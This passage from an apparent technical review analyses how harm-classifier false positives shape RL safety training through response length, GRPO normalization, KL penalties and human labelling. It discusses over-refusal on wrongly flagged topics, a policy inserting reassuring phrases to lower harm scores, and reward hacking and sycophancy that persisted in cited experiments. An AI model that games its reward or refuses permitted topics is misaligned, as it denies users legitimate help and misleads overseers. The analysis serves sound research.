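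Suppose half of the policy's answers are 250 tokens long and half are 750. The guard flags 0.5% of the short ones and 1.5% of the long ones. The formula used for a harmless feature gives a push towards short answers of 0.25 × 0.0099, or about 0.0025. The push against harm in the running example is 0.0009, so training would push nearly three times as hard for brevity as for safety. However, cutting an answer from 500 tokens to 250 raises its average reward by only half a percentage point.

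The formula probably overstates the effect because real mistakes are not independent. *FLAME* (Bakulin, Kopanichuk and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the messages in a chat. Its filter for a medical chatbot wrongly flagged about 1% of messages, and the formula predicts at least one false positive in 4.9% of five-message chats. In production, the share of chats with a reported false positive was only about 1.8 times the rate per message. The paper attributes the gap to most real use being far from the banned topics. Mistakes may also cluster within chats, and some users may not have reported them.

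The best measurements for single responses come from *TRACE*, in which Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested their own detector, also called TRACE, and an earlier one called Kelp. Both read a model's internal activations as it writes. They sorted the safe responses by length into five equal groups. On one test set, S-Eval, each detector made more than half of its false positives in the longest fifth, so the false positive rate there must have been more than four times the rate for the other responses.

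Length may not be the only cause of the false positives. Between 50% and 85% of the safe responses in S-Eval were refusals, depending on the model that wrote them. Refusals are short and easy to recognize as safe, so the longest fifth probably consisted mostly of real answers to risky questions. In WildGuard, the other test set, only 23% to 31% of the safe responses were refusals, and the link between length and false positives was less consistent.

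Garg and colleagues also compared a single classification of the finished response with a rule that flags the response if the score crosses the threshold at any token. The table shows the share of safe responses that each rule flagged.

| Model and test set | Kelp, finished response | Kelp, any token | TRACE, finished response | TRACE, any token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, WildGuard | 2.6% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
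| Qwen3-8B, S-Eval | 9.2% | 10.9% | 8.8% | 7.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WildGuard | 3.0% | 8.4% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, S-Eval | 7.7% | 12.2% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| InternLM3-8B, WildGuard | 3.7% | 6.7% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| InternLM3-8B, S-Eval | 3.6% | 7.8% | 5.0% | 4.2% |

Checking every token raised Kelp's false positive rate in all six cases, by a factor of up to 2.9. TRACE's rate hardly changed, even though its running risk score can only go up as the response gets longer. Garg and colleagues trained that score's final value to match the label of the whole response, which probably taught the detector to keep the score from building up over harmless text. So a guard can check every token without many extra false positives if its developers train it for that.

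Other guards do much worse when they judge unfinished text. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted a safe response as a false positive if a guard flagged it after any sentence. On the paper's own test set, which includes the model's reasoning as well as its answer, Qwen3Guard flagged 45% of the safe responses at some point, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 59%. Yet their F1 scores on complete responses were 95% and 92%. Many of the flags must therefore have come from text that looked harmful until the guard read the next sentence.

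Length alone does not explain those high rates. On WildGuardTest, the same two guards flagged only 8% and 15% of the safe responses, although the responses there seem to be longer. (Stopping the unsafe ones early saved 451 tokens on average, compared with 164 in the other set.)

Writing shorter responses would not avoid every false positive. In an intermediate version of HaloGuard, Lenin and colleagues found that 37.4% of the false positives came within the first three tokens of the response, so the prompt must have caused them.

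The incentive to write less should therefore be strongest when the reward comes from a guard that permanently flags a response after one bad segment. If a judge instead evaluates the finished response only once, the formula doesn't imply that longer answers will do worse.

### Do safety judges prefer a certain length?

A judge could favour long answers because they have room for context and warnings, or short ones because they contain less detail. The limited evidence shows at most a slight preference for shorter text. Longer wording had little effect on the judges that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested, and more of them favoured shorter wording than longer.

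*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a study of how well safety training survives later fine-tuning, tested whether the length of a refusal was related to its safety score. It used 998 refusals of harmful requests, between 6 and 95 words long, from models trained on three kinds of safe response. The judge gave slightly worse safety scores to longer refusals. The correlation between length and judged harm was 0.208, so length accounted for about 4% of the variation in the scores. In a second test, the judge compared short refusals with refusals padded with empty text, and gave both the safest score.

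These tests would not reveal a weak preference, because 96.3% of the refusals already had the best possible score. If the reward is a probability instead of a score from a short scale, GRPO can still train on differences too small to change the verdict. The tests also don't measure how the judge treats long and short answers to harmless questions, which make up most of the responses when harm is rare.

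Length can also affect how often judges miss harm. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) mixed harmful sentences with harmless ones and found that language models were worse at picking out the harmful sentences when the text was longer. If judges have the same weakness with responses, they would flag a harmful passage less often in a long answer, and training would reward the policy for writing more around it. However, the experiment used unrelated sentences artificially combined, and a harmful passage in a coherent answer may be easier or harder to find. By contrast, Welbl and colleagues found that Perspective's toxicity scores agreed more with people's ratings on longer text.

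### Helpfulness models have favoured long answers

Most safety training also rewards helpfulness, and the older evidence on helpfulness rewards points clearly towards longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train Llama-7B models against reward models trained on three sets of preferences: human ratings of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical questions (Stack), and automatically generated preferences between chat responses (RLCD).

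To see how much of the improvement in reward came from length, one study grouped responses whose lengths differed by at most 20 tokens and compared rewards before and after training within each group. It also trained models with a reward that depended only on how close a response was to a target length. The win rates show how often a simulated human judge preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's.

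| Preference data | Length before | Length after | Reward gain at equal length | Win rate | Win rate with length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 tokens | 230 tokens | 2% of total gain | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 tokens | 257 tokens | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 tokens | 94 tokens | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all the extra reward came from longer answers. A reward based only on length did about as well as the learned rewards, although the simulated judge may have favoured long answers.

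The preference for longer responses was hard to remove. Singhal and colleagues tried a stronger KL penalty, a direct penalty on length and several other training changes, but in every run that worked, responses were still longer than before training. When they balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers didn't win more often, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.72 to −0.13. But the reward model then picked the better answer only 52.6% of the time, barely above chance.

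These are 2023 models, and newer reward models may depend less on length. But even a slight preference for longer answers could outweigh the risk of false positives. At a false-positive rate of 0.2% per 100 tokens, each additional 100 tokens lowers the average reward by about 0.002. A rise of 0.002 in a helpfulness score between 0 and 1 would offset that. So with a helpfulness model in the reward, answers could easily get longer even if the guard flags long ones more often.

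### Can a policy learn to hit a particular length?

Egashira and colleagues tested length-dependent errors in their arithmetic task. Their verifier rewarded wrong answers if the response length fell within a certain interval, which corresponds to missed harm. In most runs, the policy did not learn to exploit this well. The share of wrong answers that earned a reward stayed below 30%, and training was only delayed, whereas most of their other systematic wrong rewards caused a plateau or collapse.

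Wider intervals were easier to exploit. With some, the share of wrong answers that were rewarded rose to about 50%, and accuracy levelled off early. Intervals near 300 also did more damage than others, probably because responses settle at about that length when the verifier is perfect. The policy mostly benefited from the error when its responses were already the right length.

When a harm classifier flags long text more often, learning to write shorter text is easier than learning to hit a narrow range of lengths, because any shortening helps a little and the policy can improve in small steps. Singhal and colleagues' runs show that reinforcement learning can change length a great deal when the reward rises steadily with it, but they rewarded longer text. Egashira and colleagues did not test a verifier that rejects correct answers because of their length, which would be the closest match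 to a harm classifier that flags harmless text for being long.

### How GRPO treats long responses

The optimizer can change length even if the classifier has no preference. In the simple form of the GRPO update, every token in a response gets the full advantage, however long the response is. The original version also divides by the number of tokens in the response, |y_i|:

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})$$

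The inner sum runs over the tokens of the response, and each token's weight is the advantage divided by the response's length. If the classifier flags one response out of eight, that response has an advantage of −2.65. Each of its tokens then has a weight of about −0.013 if the response has 200 tokens, but only −0.0013 if it has 2,000. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this favours long responses among the bad ones and short responses among the good ones.

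"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" proposed a corrected version of GRPO called Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), which divides by a constant instead of by the length of each response. It also does not divide by the standard deviation, so in a group of eight with one flagged response, the flagged response has an advantage of −0.875 and each of the others has +0.125.

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems. Responses got longer with both methods as the model improved. With GRPO, they kept getting longer even when the reward was rising more slowly, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter on the tests. Dr. GRPO removes both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing by length. Dividing by the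 standard deviation gives extra weight to very hard questions, where most answers are wrong, and this could also have affected length.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) provides some support from separate experiments, in which a simplified training method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect responses than when it used only correct ones. The problem also occurs outside GRPO. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although the published PPO formula doesn't include it.

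Random harm flags don't push GRPO toward longer responses on average. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that training only on bad responses encourages longer outputs, but GRPO also rewards the unflagged responses in the group. When flags are random, each response's advantage therefore averages zero, and dividing it by the response's length leaves that average at zero.

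Dividing the advantage by answer length also does not reverse the incentive to avoid flags by writing less. If the guard flags long answers more often than short ones, long answers have a negative advantage on average and short answers a positive one, and the division changes the size of these advantages but not their sign.

Dividing by length matters more for responses that the classifier is right to flag. In the running example, a harmful response has an average advantage of −2.32 whatever its length. In a 2,000-token response, the opening words that agree to a harmful request are pushed down only a tenth as hard as they would be in a 200-token response. Harm in long answers should therefore disappear more slowly. Long harmful answers are too rare to change the average length much, but they could make up a growing share of the remaining harm. If harm is also harder to detect in long text,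 the two effects would reinforce each other.

The same applies to a harmless feature that the classifier wrongly penalizes. Text with the feature has a negative average advantage, and a long answer is penalized less per token than a short one. During training, a policy could therefore keep a harmless topic that the classifier flags in its detailed answers for longer than in its brief ones, unless the classifier also flags long text more often. This follows from the formula, but none of these experiments tested it.

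Egashira and colleagues saw the same pattern of results with other algorithms, including Dr. GRPO, so changing the optimizer wouldn't remove the influence of the classifier's errors.

### Which way does length move overall?

None of the measurements above come from a policy trained against a harm classifier, so the overall direction has to be inferred. If the harm penalty is the only reward, the average response should get shorter, mainly because the policy refuses more often and because short answers draw fewer flags from a guard that checks each segment. If the reward includes a helpfulness model that scores detailed answers higher, ordinary answers may well get longer. The same run can produce more refusals on sensitive prompts and longer answers on the rest, which could leave the average length unchanged.

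Developers often make the cause harder to identify by controlling length directly. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which describes safety training for agents, the reward falls once a turn is longer than 400 tokens. The penalty for a turn of L tokens is

$$\max\left(0,\frac{L-400}{400}\right)$$

An 800-token turn therefore loses one point, and the judge's score for safety and appropriateness ranges from 0 to 3. With a guard that makes errors at 0.2% per 100 tokens, going from 400 to 800 tokens would lower the score by only 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. Relative to the range of each score, the explicit length penalty is about 40 times as large, so it would hide any shortening caused by false positives.

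The examples used in supervised safety training also affect length. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, refusals averaged 17 words after training on a fixed refusal, 26 after training on the dataset's original safe responses, and 71 after training on explanations tailored to the request. Switching from fixed refusals to tailored explanations would make refusals about four times as long, even if the harm classifier had no effect. Measuring the length of refusals and of answers to harmless prompts separately, just before and after reinforcement learning, would separate most of these effects.

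## What does a KL penalty prevent, and what does it let through?

Refusing everything, dropping a topic and writing much shorter answers all move the policy away from the reference model, and a KL penalty grows with that distance. Its size depends on how unlikely the new behavior was under the reference model, not on whether users would miss what disappeared. The penalty is therefore large for constant refusal but very small for losing a rare topic.

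### The policy that training aims at

For a single prompt, the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Its unit is the nat, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Training maximizes the average reward minus β times this quantity. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

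$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*),\qquad \pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The policy appears on the right only in the last term, which is smallest when π equals π*. The best possible policy is therefore the reference distribution with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then normalized. This is called the tilted distribution.

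A developer can approximate the optimal policy under a KL penalty without training. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) describes a method that draws several responses from the reference model and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/β). The approximation improves as the number of responses grows.

Suppose an unflagged response earns a reward of 1 and a flagged one earns 0, so that β is measured as a fraction of the penalty for a flag. Tilting divides the probability of every flagged response, relative to any unflagged one, by e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

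### Flags that change and flags that stay the same

If the classifier draws its errors afresh each time, it can flag a text once and pass it the next time. A response's average reward then depends only on whether it is harmful, and the gap between harmless and harmful responses is J. The odds of harm fall by a factor of e^(J/β), compared with e^(1/β) for a perfect classifier. The noise has the same effect as multiplying the true penalty by J, or dividing β by J, and it doesn't change the mix of harmless responses. Rare harm takes much longer to train away, but an unlimited run would reduce its odds by the same factor as those of common harm.

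If the same text always gets the same flag, the tilt lowers true and false positives by the same factor. In 100,000 responses from the running example, the 90 correct flags and the 999 false ones shrink together, so precision stays at 8.3% whatever β is. The 10 harmful responses that the classifier misses increase slightly, to about 10.1, because the probability taken from flagged text is spread over unflagged text.

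The next table shows how much of the original harm is left in the tilted distribution.

| β | Perfect classifier | Errors redrawn each time | Same text, same flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 41% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 17% | 22% |
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 1.2% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 0.01% | 10% |

Most classifiers are consistent, but the policy is unlikely to reach the result in the last column, because it would have to learn the flag of each individual text and it rarely samples the same long response twice. Because a neural network generalizes, an update that lowers the probability of one response also lowers the probability of similar ones. If the policy can only raise or lower the probability of whole groups of similar responses, the best it can do is multiply each group's probability by exp(r/β), where r is the group's average reward.

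If the false positives are scattered without a pattern, every group of harmless responses has the same average reward, and the result is the same as with redrawn errors. Generalizing protects the policy from these mistakes, but it makes systematic errors worse. In the earlier example, the classifier flagged 15% of the harmless responses with a certain feature. A policy that can only make the feature more or less common will also suppress the 85% it didn't flag.

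### The price of each change

When a policy stops giving one kind of response, its KL divergence from the reference model is smallest if the other responses keep their original proportions. If the removed kind made up a share w of the reference model's responses, each remaining response becomes 1/(1−w) times as probable, so the KL divergence is −ln(1−w). *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) derives this value for a policy that always passes a yes/no check.

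The next table lists the KL divergence of each change in the running example. It includes the feature from the earlier example and assumes the classifier never flags refusals. The last column gives the value of β below which making the whole change is better than making no change.

| Change | Price in nats | Gain in average reward | Worthwhile if β is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never give a harmful response | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.89 |
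| Avoid every flagged response | 0.011 | 0.0109 | 0.99 |
| Drop a feature found in 5% of responses | 0.051 | 0.0074 | 0.14 |
| Always refuse, starting from 50% | 0.69 | 0.0109 | 0.016 |
| Always refuse, starting from 10% | 2.3 | 0.0109 | 0.0047 |
| Always refuse, starting from 1% | 4.6 | 0.0109 | 0.0024 |

No change can raise average reward by more than 0.0109, because only 1.09% of responses lose any reward. Even a weak KL penalty is therefore enough to prevent constant refusal in a model that rarely refuses. The protection is weaker on prompts the model already refuses often.

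The best policy usually makes a change only partly. The following table shows the best policy for each behavior separately at several values of β, assuming the policy can adjust only how common that behavior is. The last column is for prompts about a topic on which the classifier flags every answer.

| β | Harm left, as a share of the original | Feature, originally 5% | Refusals on ordinary prompts, originally 1% | Refusals on the flagged topic, originally 1% |
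|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 4.3% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.01% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 99.6% |
| 0.01 | almost none | almost none | 2.9% | almost 100% |
| 0.001 | almost none | almost none | 99.8% | almost 100% |

With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, training removes almost all harm on ordinary prompts and hardly changes refusals. On the flagged topic, however, the policy refuses nearly every time, because refusing there avoids the full harm penalty on average, rather than a hundredth of it. A KL penalty strong enough to prevent these refusals would also leave a good deal of harm in place.

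The policy learns to avoid the feature first, but in the table harm falls much further. During training, the push against the feature was about eight times as strong as the push against harm. In the tilted distribution, only the difference in reward determines how much rarer each becomes. At β = 0.1, harm ends up about 7,000 times rarer and the feature only about four times rarer. Real training runs are finite, so a run can stop after the policy has suppressed the feature but before harm has fallen much. The KL penalty limits how far the feature falls, but it doesn't speed up the reduction in harm.

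### What β amounts to in practice

Many developers use no KL penalty. Dymetman cites recent work that drops it because it hinders long reasoning, and several of the noise experiments described earlier also set β to zero. Park and colleagues found that a weight of 0.001 did not stop random rewards from lowering the model's entropy. That weight would also be too small to prevent constant refusal in the running example with a harm penalty of 1. The comparison is loose, because they trained on mathematics, where a policy can gain far more than 0.0109 in reward by changing.

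A value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the penalty for flagged answers. In the Qwen Team's combined reward, a guard flag took about 10 points from an answer with a helpfulness score of zero. A β of 0.01 would be about a thousandth of that penalty, but a hundredth of a penalty of 1.

GRPO's group normalization divides the rewards, but not the KL penalty, by the group's standard deviation, so a small standard deviation weakens the penalty relative to the rewards. In very large groups, the running example's standard deviation is about 0.10, which makes a flag count 9.6 times as much. In groups of eight, flagged and unflagged responses differ by about 2.6 in average advantage, so a flag counts about 2.6 times as much. The threshold for constant refusal rises from 0.0024 to about 0.023 in very large groups and about 0.006 in groups of eight. Park and colleagues left out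 the division, as Dr. GRPO does, so their KL penalty is not weakened in this way.

In very large groups, the effect grows as training lowers the flag rate. At a flag rate of 0.1%, the standard deviation is about 0.03, and a flag counts about 32 times as much. A β that was strong enough early in the run may be too weak later, when more of the flags are wrong. In groups of eight, the factor never exceeds about 2.65.

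Some developers adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. This is risky when harm is rare, because removing all harm takes only 0.001 nats, and a target of 5 nats leaves almost all of the divergence for other changes. If the policy stays below the target, the adjustment lowers β until the policy moves further, and 5 nats is enough for it to refuse every request.

Dymetman suggests choosing the share of responses that should pass the check and working out β from that. If the reference model's flag rate is q₀ and the desired rate is q, the formula is

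$$\frac{1}{\beta}=\ln\frac{1-q}{q}-\ln\frac{1-q_0}{q_0}$$

Cutting the running example's flag rate tenfold takes a β of about 0.43, and cutting it a hundredfold takes about 0.22. A target flag rate is easier to interpret than β, but a target below the classifier's false positive rate has the same problem as the limits on harm discussed earlier.

### Why a missing topic hardly shows

Welbl and colleagues proved a bound that explains why the usual measures can miss the loss of a topic. They considered a filter that rejects text a classifier dislikes but accepts any text with a probability of at least ε. Such a filter cannot make a document less than ε times as probable as before. For a document of n tokens, the loss per token therefore rises by at most

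$$\frac{-\ln\varepsilon}{n}$$

The bound holds however biased the classifier is. Welbl and colleagues give the example of a classifier that flags every text mentioning female actors. With ε at one in a hundred million, the filter almost never lets a rejected text through, yet the loss on a 500-token document rises by at most 0.037 per token. When Welbl and colleagues calculated limits on the rise for their own filters, the limit was at most 0.05 for every group of people they tested at three of the four thresholds.

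The tilted distribution is a filter of this kind. It accepts flagged responses with probability e^(−1/β), so the loss rises by at most 1/(βn) per token. At β = 0.1 and n = 500 tokens, that limit is 0.02, even though each flagged response has become about 22,000 times rarer.

The KL penalty has a similar limitation because it averages over the policy's responses. If a topic comes up in one response in a thousand, abandoning it adds about 0.001 nats to the KL divergence, the same amount as removing all the harm in the running example. A low KL divergence at the end of training therefore shows that most of the policy's writing has stayed the same, but not whether the policy stopped giving weapons advice or stopped answering harmless questions about a minority religion.

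### When the model cannot reach the optimum

With no KL penalty, every policy that avoids all flags earns the same reward, whether it writes varied answers or repeats one sentence. Dymetman shows that even a tiny penalty coefficient β would break the tie in theory. As β approaches zero, the tilted distribution approaches the reference model with the flagged responses removed and the relative probabilities of the remaining responses unchanged.

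A real model may not be able to represent that distribution, because the flag can depend on a combination of distant words while the model picks one token at a time. Dymetman illustrates the problem with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence passed if its first and last tokens matched, which happened about 35% of the time in the reference model. The policy could choose each token based only on the one before it, so it had no access to the first token when choosing the last.

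At β = 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, although the other six valid sequences should have had about 49% between them. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one of the three. The same type of model could have come much closer to the right distribution, but a low β made passing the check more important than keeping variety. For very low β, the policy collapsed even when Dymetman gave the model access to both earlier tokens, so the model's limits were not the only cause.

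Collapsing gains a policy much less reward in the running example than in the toy problem. Passing every time raised the average reward by 0.65 in the toy problem, compared with at most 0.0109 here. If the reference model gives one particular refusal sentence 0.1% of the time, always giving it produces a KL divergence of 6.9 nats, so doing this raises the reward after the KL penalty only if β is below about 0.0016. The risk of collapse is greatest on topics that the classifier always flags, where the gain is as large as the full penalty for a flag.

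Dymetman discusses training methods that reward the policy for covering all the valid responses, such as fitting the model to samples that have passed the check. In the toy problem, the best policy by that standard kept much more variety but passed the check only 39% of the time. If a harm classifier has many false positives, accepting more failures to keep that variety could be reasonable for ordinary topics, but not for the most dangerous ones.

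### Where the reward and the penalty balance

Rad and colleagues add the KL penalty to their equation for the share of bad responses. In the two-response model it becomes

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2-\beta\,p(1-p)\left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

where p_ref is the reference model's share. Without the penalty, p goes to zero or one unless J is exactly zero. With it, p settles at a single stable value in between. That value is below p_ref if J is positive, equal to p_ref if J is zero and above it if J is negative. A KL penalty can therefore keep a misleading classifier from ruining the policy completely, but it cannot make the policy learn the right thing from it.

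The case where J is zero matters when no harm is left and random flags make the policy wander. The penalty pulls the policy back more strongly the further it moves from the reference model, so its behavior fluctuates around the reference model's, and fluctuates more widely when the penalty is weaker.

The equation suggests that even a small penalty could block most of the progress in reducing rare harm. The reward term contains p² and the KL term contains p, so the reward term shrinks faster as p falls. With β = 0.01, a learning rate of 1 and very large groups, the running example's prevalence would fall only from 0.1% to about 0.06%. However, the tilted distribution for the same settings contains practically no harm of the kind the classifier can detect.

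This pessimistic result probably comes from how the equation combines the reward and the penalty. Rad and colleagues use ordinary gradient steps for the reward but natural-gradient steps for the penalty, which cancel one factor of p(1−p). In GRPO, both terms update the same parameters in the same way. If both have the factor p²(1−p)², they balance exactly at the tilted distribution, however rare the harm is, though getting there still takes a long time. Rad and colleagues set β to zero in their experiments, so they tested neither version.

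### Over-optimization and extreme scores

The standard argument for a KL penalty is that a reward model is most reliable on text similar to its training data. Gao and colleagues (2023) supported this with experiments on what they called overoptimization. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) summarizes their result as showing that, when the reward is flawed, letting the KL divergence grow too large eventually lowers the true quality of the output.

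Kwa and colleagues found that whether limiting the KL divergence is enough to prevent this depends on how often the reward takes extreme values. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. With such a reward, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the reference model stays arbitrarily small.

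Suppose the reference model has a 1/t² chance of producing a response with a reward above t. A response with a reward of about a million then has a probability of about one in a trillion. If the policy produces one once in 100,000 responses and otherwise matches the reference model, its average reward rises by about 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00015 nats. If the extreme reward is an error, the policy scores much higher without being any better. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

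When rewards are light-tailed, a limited KL divergence allows only a limited gain in reward. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens. They doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice, and a harm classifier's false positives on particular topics are not.

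Two reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, the larger one's scores were close to a normal distribution. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

A harm classifier's yes/no verdict or probability lies between 0 and 1, so catastrophic Goodhart cannot happen. That limit doesn't apply to raw logits, because the logit of a probability g, ln(g/(1−g)), has no upper or lower bound. Suppose adding a reassuring phrase to an answer that is harmless either way lowers the classifier's probability of harm from 2% to 0.01%. With the probability as the reward and β = 1, tilting makes the answer with the phrase about 2% more likely relative to the one without it.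 With the negative logit as the reward, it becomes about 200 times more likely.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation brings back part of this problem. In Lee and colleagues' experiments with a probability reward, the standard deviation was about 0.06 early in training, which would make β about 17 times weaker. A bounded reward limits how much a policy can gain from one strange text, but it doesn't stop the policy from adding the same phrase to every answer.

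### Does training bring the policy closer to the right one?

*Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues, 2026), a paper on generating images and molecules, proves a rule for approximate rewards. If the true and approximate rewards follow a joint normal distribution, tilting by the approximate one multiplies the original KL distance to the correct tilt by 1 − R². R² is 1 minus the ratio of the error variance to the variance of the true reward, so it is negative if the errors vary more than the true reward does. In the running example, the error variance is about ten times that of the true reward, so R² is about −9. By this rule, tilting by the flags would leave the policy about ten times as far from the correct one as the reference model was. Cutting the penalty for a flag to about 8% of its size would raise R² to about 0.07, leaving about 93% of the original distance.

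Flags are not normally distributed, so the rule is only a rough guide to them. The exact distance is easy to calculate for a classifier that always gives the same text the same flag. At β = 0.1, the reference model is 0.0090 nats from the policy that a perfect classifier would produce, and the policy tilted by the actual flags is 0.0110 nats away. The tilted policy has removed 90% of the harm, but it has also lost so much harmless text that by this measure it is worse than the reference model. At β = 0.01, avoiding harm counts for more, and training reduces the distance from 0.099 to 0.020 nats. Whether training is worthwhile therefore depends on how much the developer values staying close to the reference model, even when training prevents the same amount of harm.

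### Rare harm with a high score

Missed harm can also grow if something else in the reward favors it. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a model that seldom gives bad responses and a judge that scores them slightly above good ones. The judge looks accurate on the model's ordinary output because the bad responses it misjudges are rare. But if β is low enough, the tilted distribution consists mostly of those bad responses.

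In the running example, 1 response in 10,000 is harmful but goes unflagged. With a reward based only on flags, these responses score the same as harmless ones, so tilting barely changes how common they are. Suppose a helpfulness model also scores them 0.1 higher, perhaps because they answer a dangerous question in full. Their share then rises to about 2.7 in 10,000 at β = 0.1 and to 69% at β = 0.01.

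Real training would probably not go that far, because missed harmful responses resemble the ones the classifier catches, and the policy would learn to avoid both. The risk is greatest when the missed responses share a trait, such as a format or language that the classifier handles badly. Checking more of the model's typical output may not reveal the problem in time. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), Dandapanthula and colleagues found that reward hacking persisted after they corrected the judge with labels on the original model's outputs.

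## How can false positives be measured and corrected during training?

A developer can find out how many flags are wrong by having people label some of the policy's responses, but a random sample contains very few harmful ones. In the running example, 10,000 random responses would include about 10 harmful ones. A count of 10 is consistent with any true rate of harm from about 0.05% to 0.18%, which is too wide a range to show whether training has halved the harm.

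For the 95% margin of error to be a fraction ε of the true rate p, the number of random labels has to be about

$$n\approx\frac{1.96^2\,(1-p)}{p\,\varepsilon^2}$$

| Goal, when about 1 response in 1,000 is harmful | Random labels |
|---|---|
| Estimate the rate to within half its value | 15,000 |
| Estimate the rate to within a fifth of its value | 96,000 |
| Detect a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% four times out of five | 47,000 before and 47,000 after |

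A sample with no harmful responses is also weak evidence that harm is rare, unless the sample is large. Zhu and Kang found no errors in 100 hand-checked labels, which shows only that the error rate was probably below 3%. This limit is inversely proportional to the sample size, so it takes about 3,000 responses, all harmless, to put the harm rate below 0.1%.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter for a story generator that had to reject any new sentence that injured a character. Contractors labelled 100,033 passages, each at least twice, and found injuries in 2,447. The original filter missed two of these. Three later versions, trained on examples written to fool the filter, each missed two or three, so even a test this large could not distinguish the versions. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a test with as many harmful examples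 would take about 2.4 million labelled passages.

As a substitute, Ziegler and colleagues timed how long contractors took to write an injury that the filter missed. Contractors using a tool that suggested word changes took 13 minutes with the original filter and 26 with the last version. This measures missed harm but not false positives. The filters flagged about a quarter of the harmless passages, so only about one flag in eleven was correct. Raters saw no loss of quality, because the generator could write another sentence. In reinforcement learning, each false flag would have lowered the probability of harmless text.

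### Sampling flagged and unflagged responses separately

Labelling flagged responses is much more efficient. Suppose reviewers label n_F flagged responses and find h_F harmful, then label n_U unflagged ones and find h_U harmful. If q is the flag rate, the estimated prevalence is

$$\hat p=q\,\frac{h_F}{n_F}+(1-q)\,\frac{h_U}{n_U}$$

In the running example, labeling 500 flagged responses would give an estimated precision of 8.3%, plus or minus 2.4 points. That amounts to 90 correct flags in 100,000 responses, plus or minus 26. Estimating that count with the same margin of error from a random sample of all responses would take about 50,000 labels.

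Missed harm still takes many labels to measure, because only about 1 unflagged response in 10,000 is harmful. If reviewers label 500 unflagged responses, each one they mark as harmful adds 0.2 percentage points to the estimate of overall prevalence, whose true value is 0.1%. A single labelling mistake can therefore triple the estimate, so a second person should check every response marked as harmful.

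The classifier's scores can help reviewers find missed harm. Suppose 1 in 10,000 unflagged responses is harmful, and half of the harmful ones are in the highest-scoring 1%. Then about 1 in 200 of that 1% is harmful, compared with 1 in 20,000 of the rest. Reviewers can label more of the high-scoring responses and weight the results to compensate, as Welbl and colleagues did with toxicity scores. But this sample will still miss most of the harm that the classifier confidently scores as safe.

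Developers can also test the classifier on text whose correct label they already know. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote correct mathematics answers in ways that preserve their meaning, so every rejection of a rewrite was an error. This produced 307,420 verdicts without any hand labelling. A developer could similarly change the dialect, length or one suspicious word of a response that people have judged harmless. However, preserved meaning is harder to guarantee in ordinary prose than in mathematics, and the method only tests features that someone thought to vary.

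### Following the errors as the policy changes

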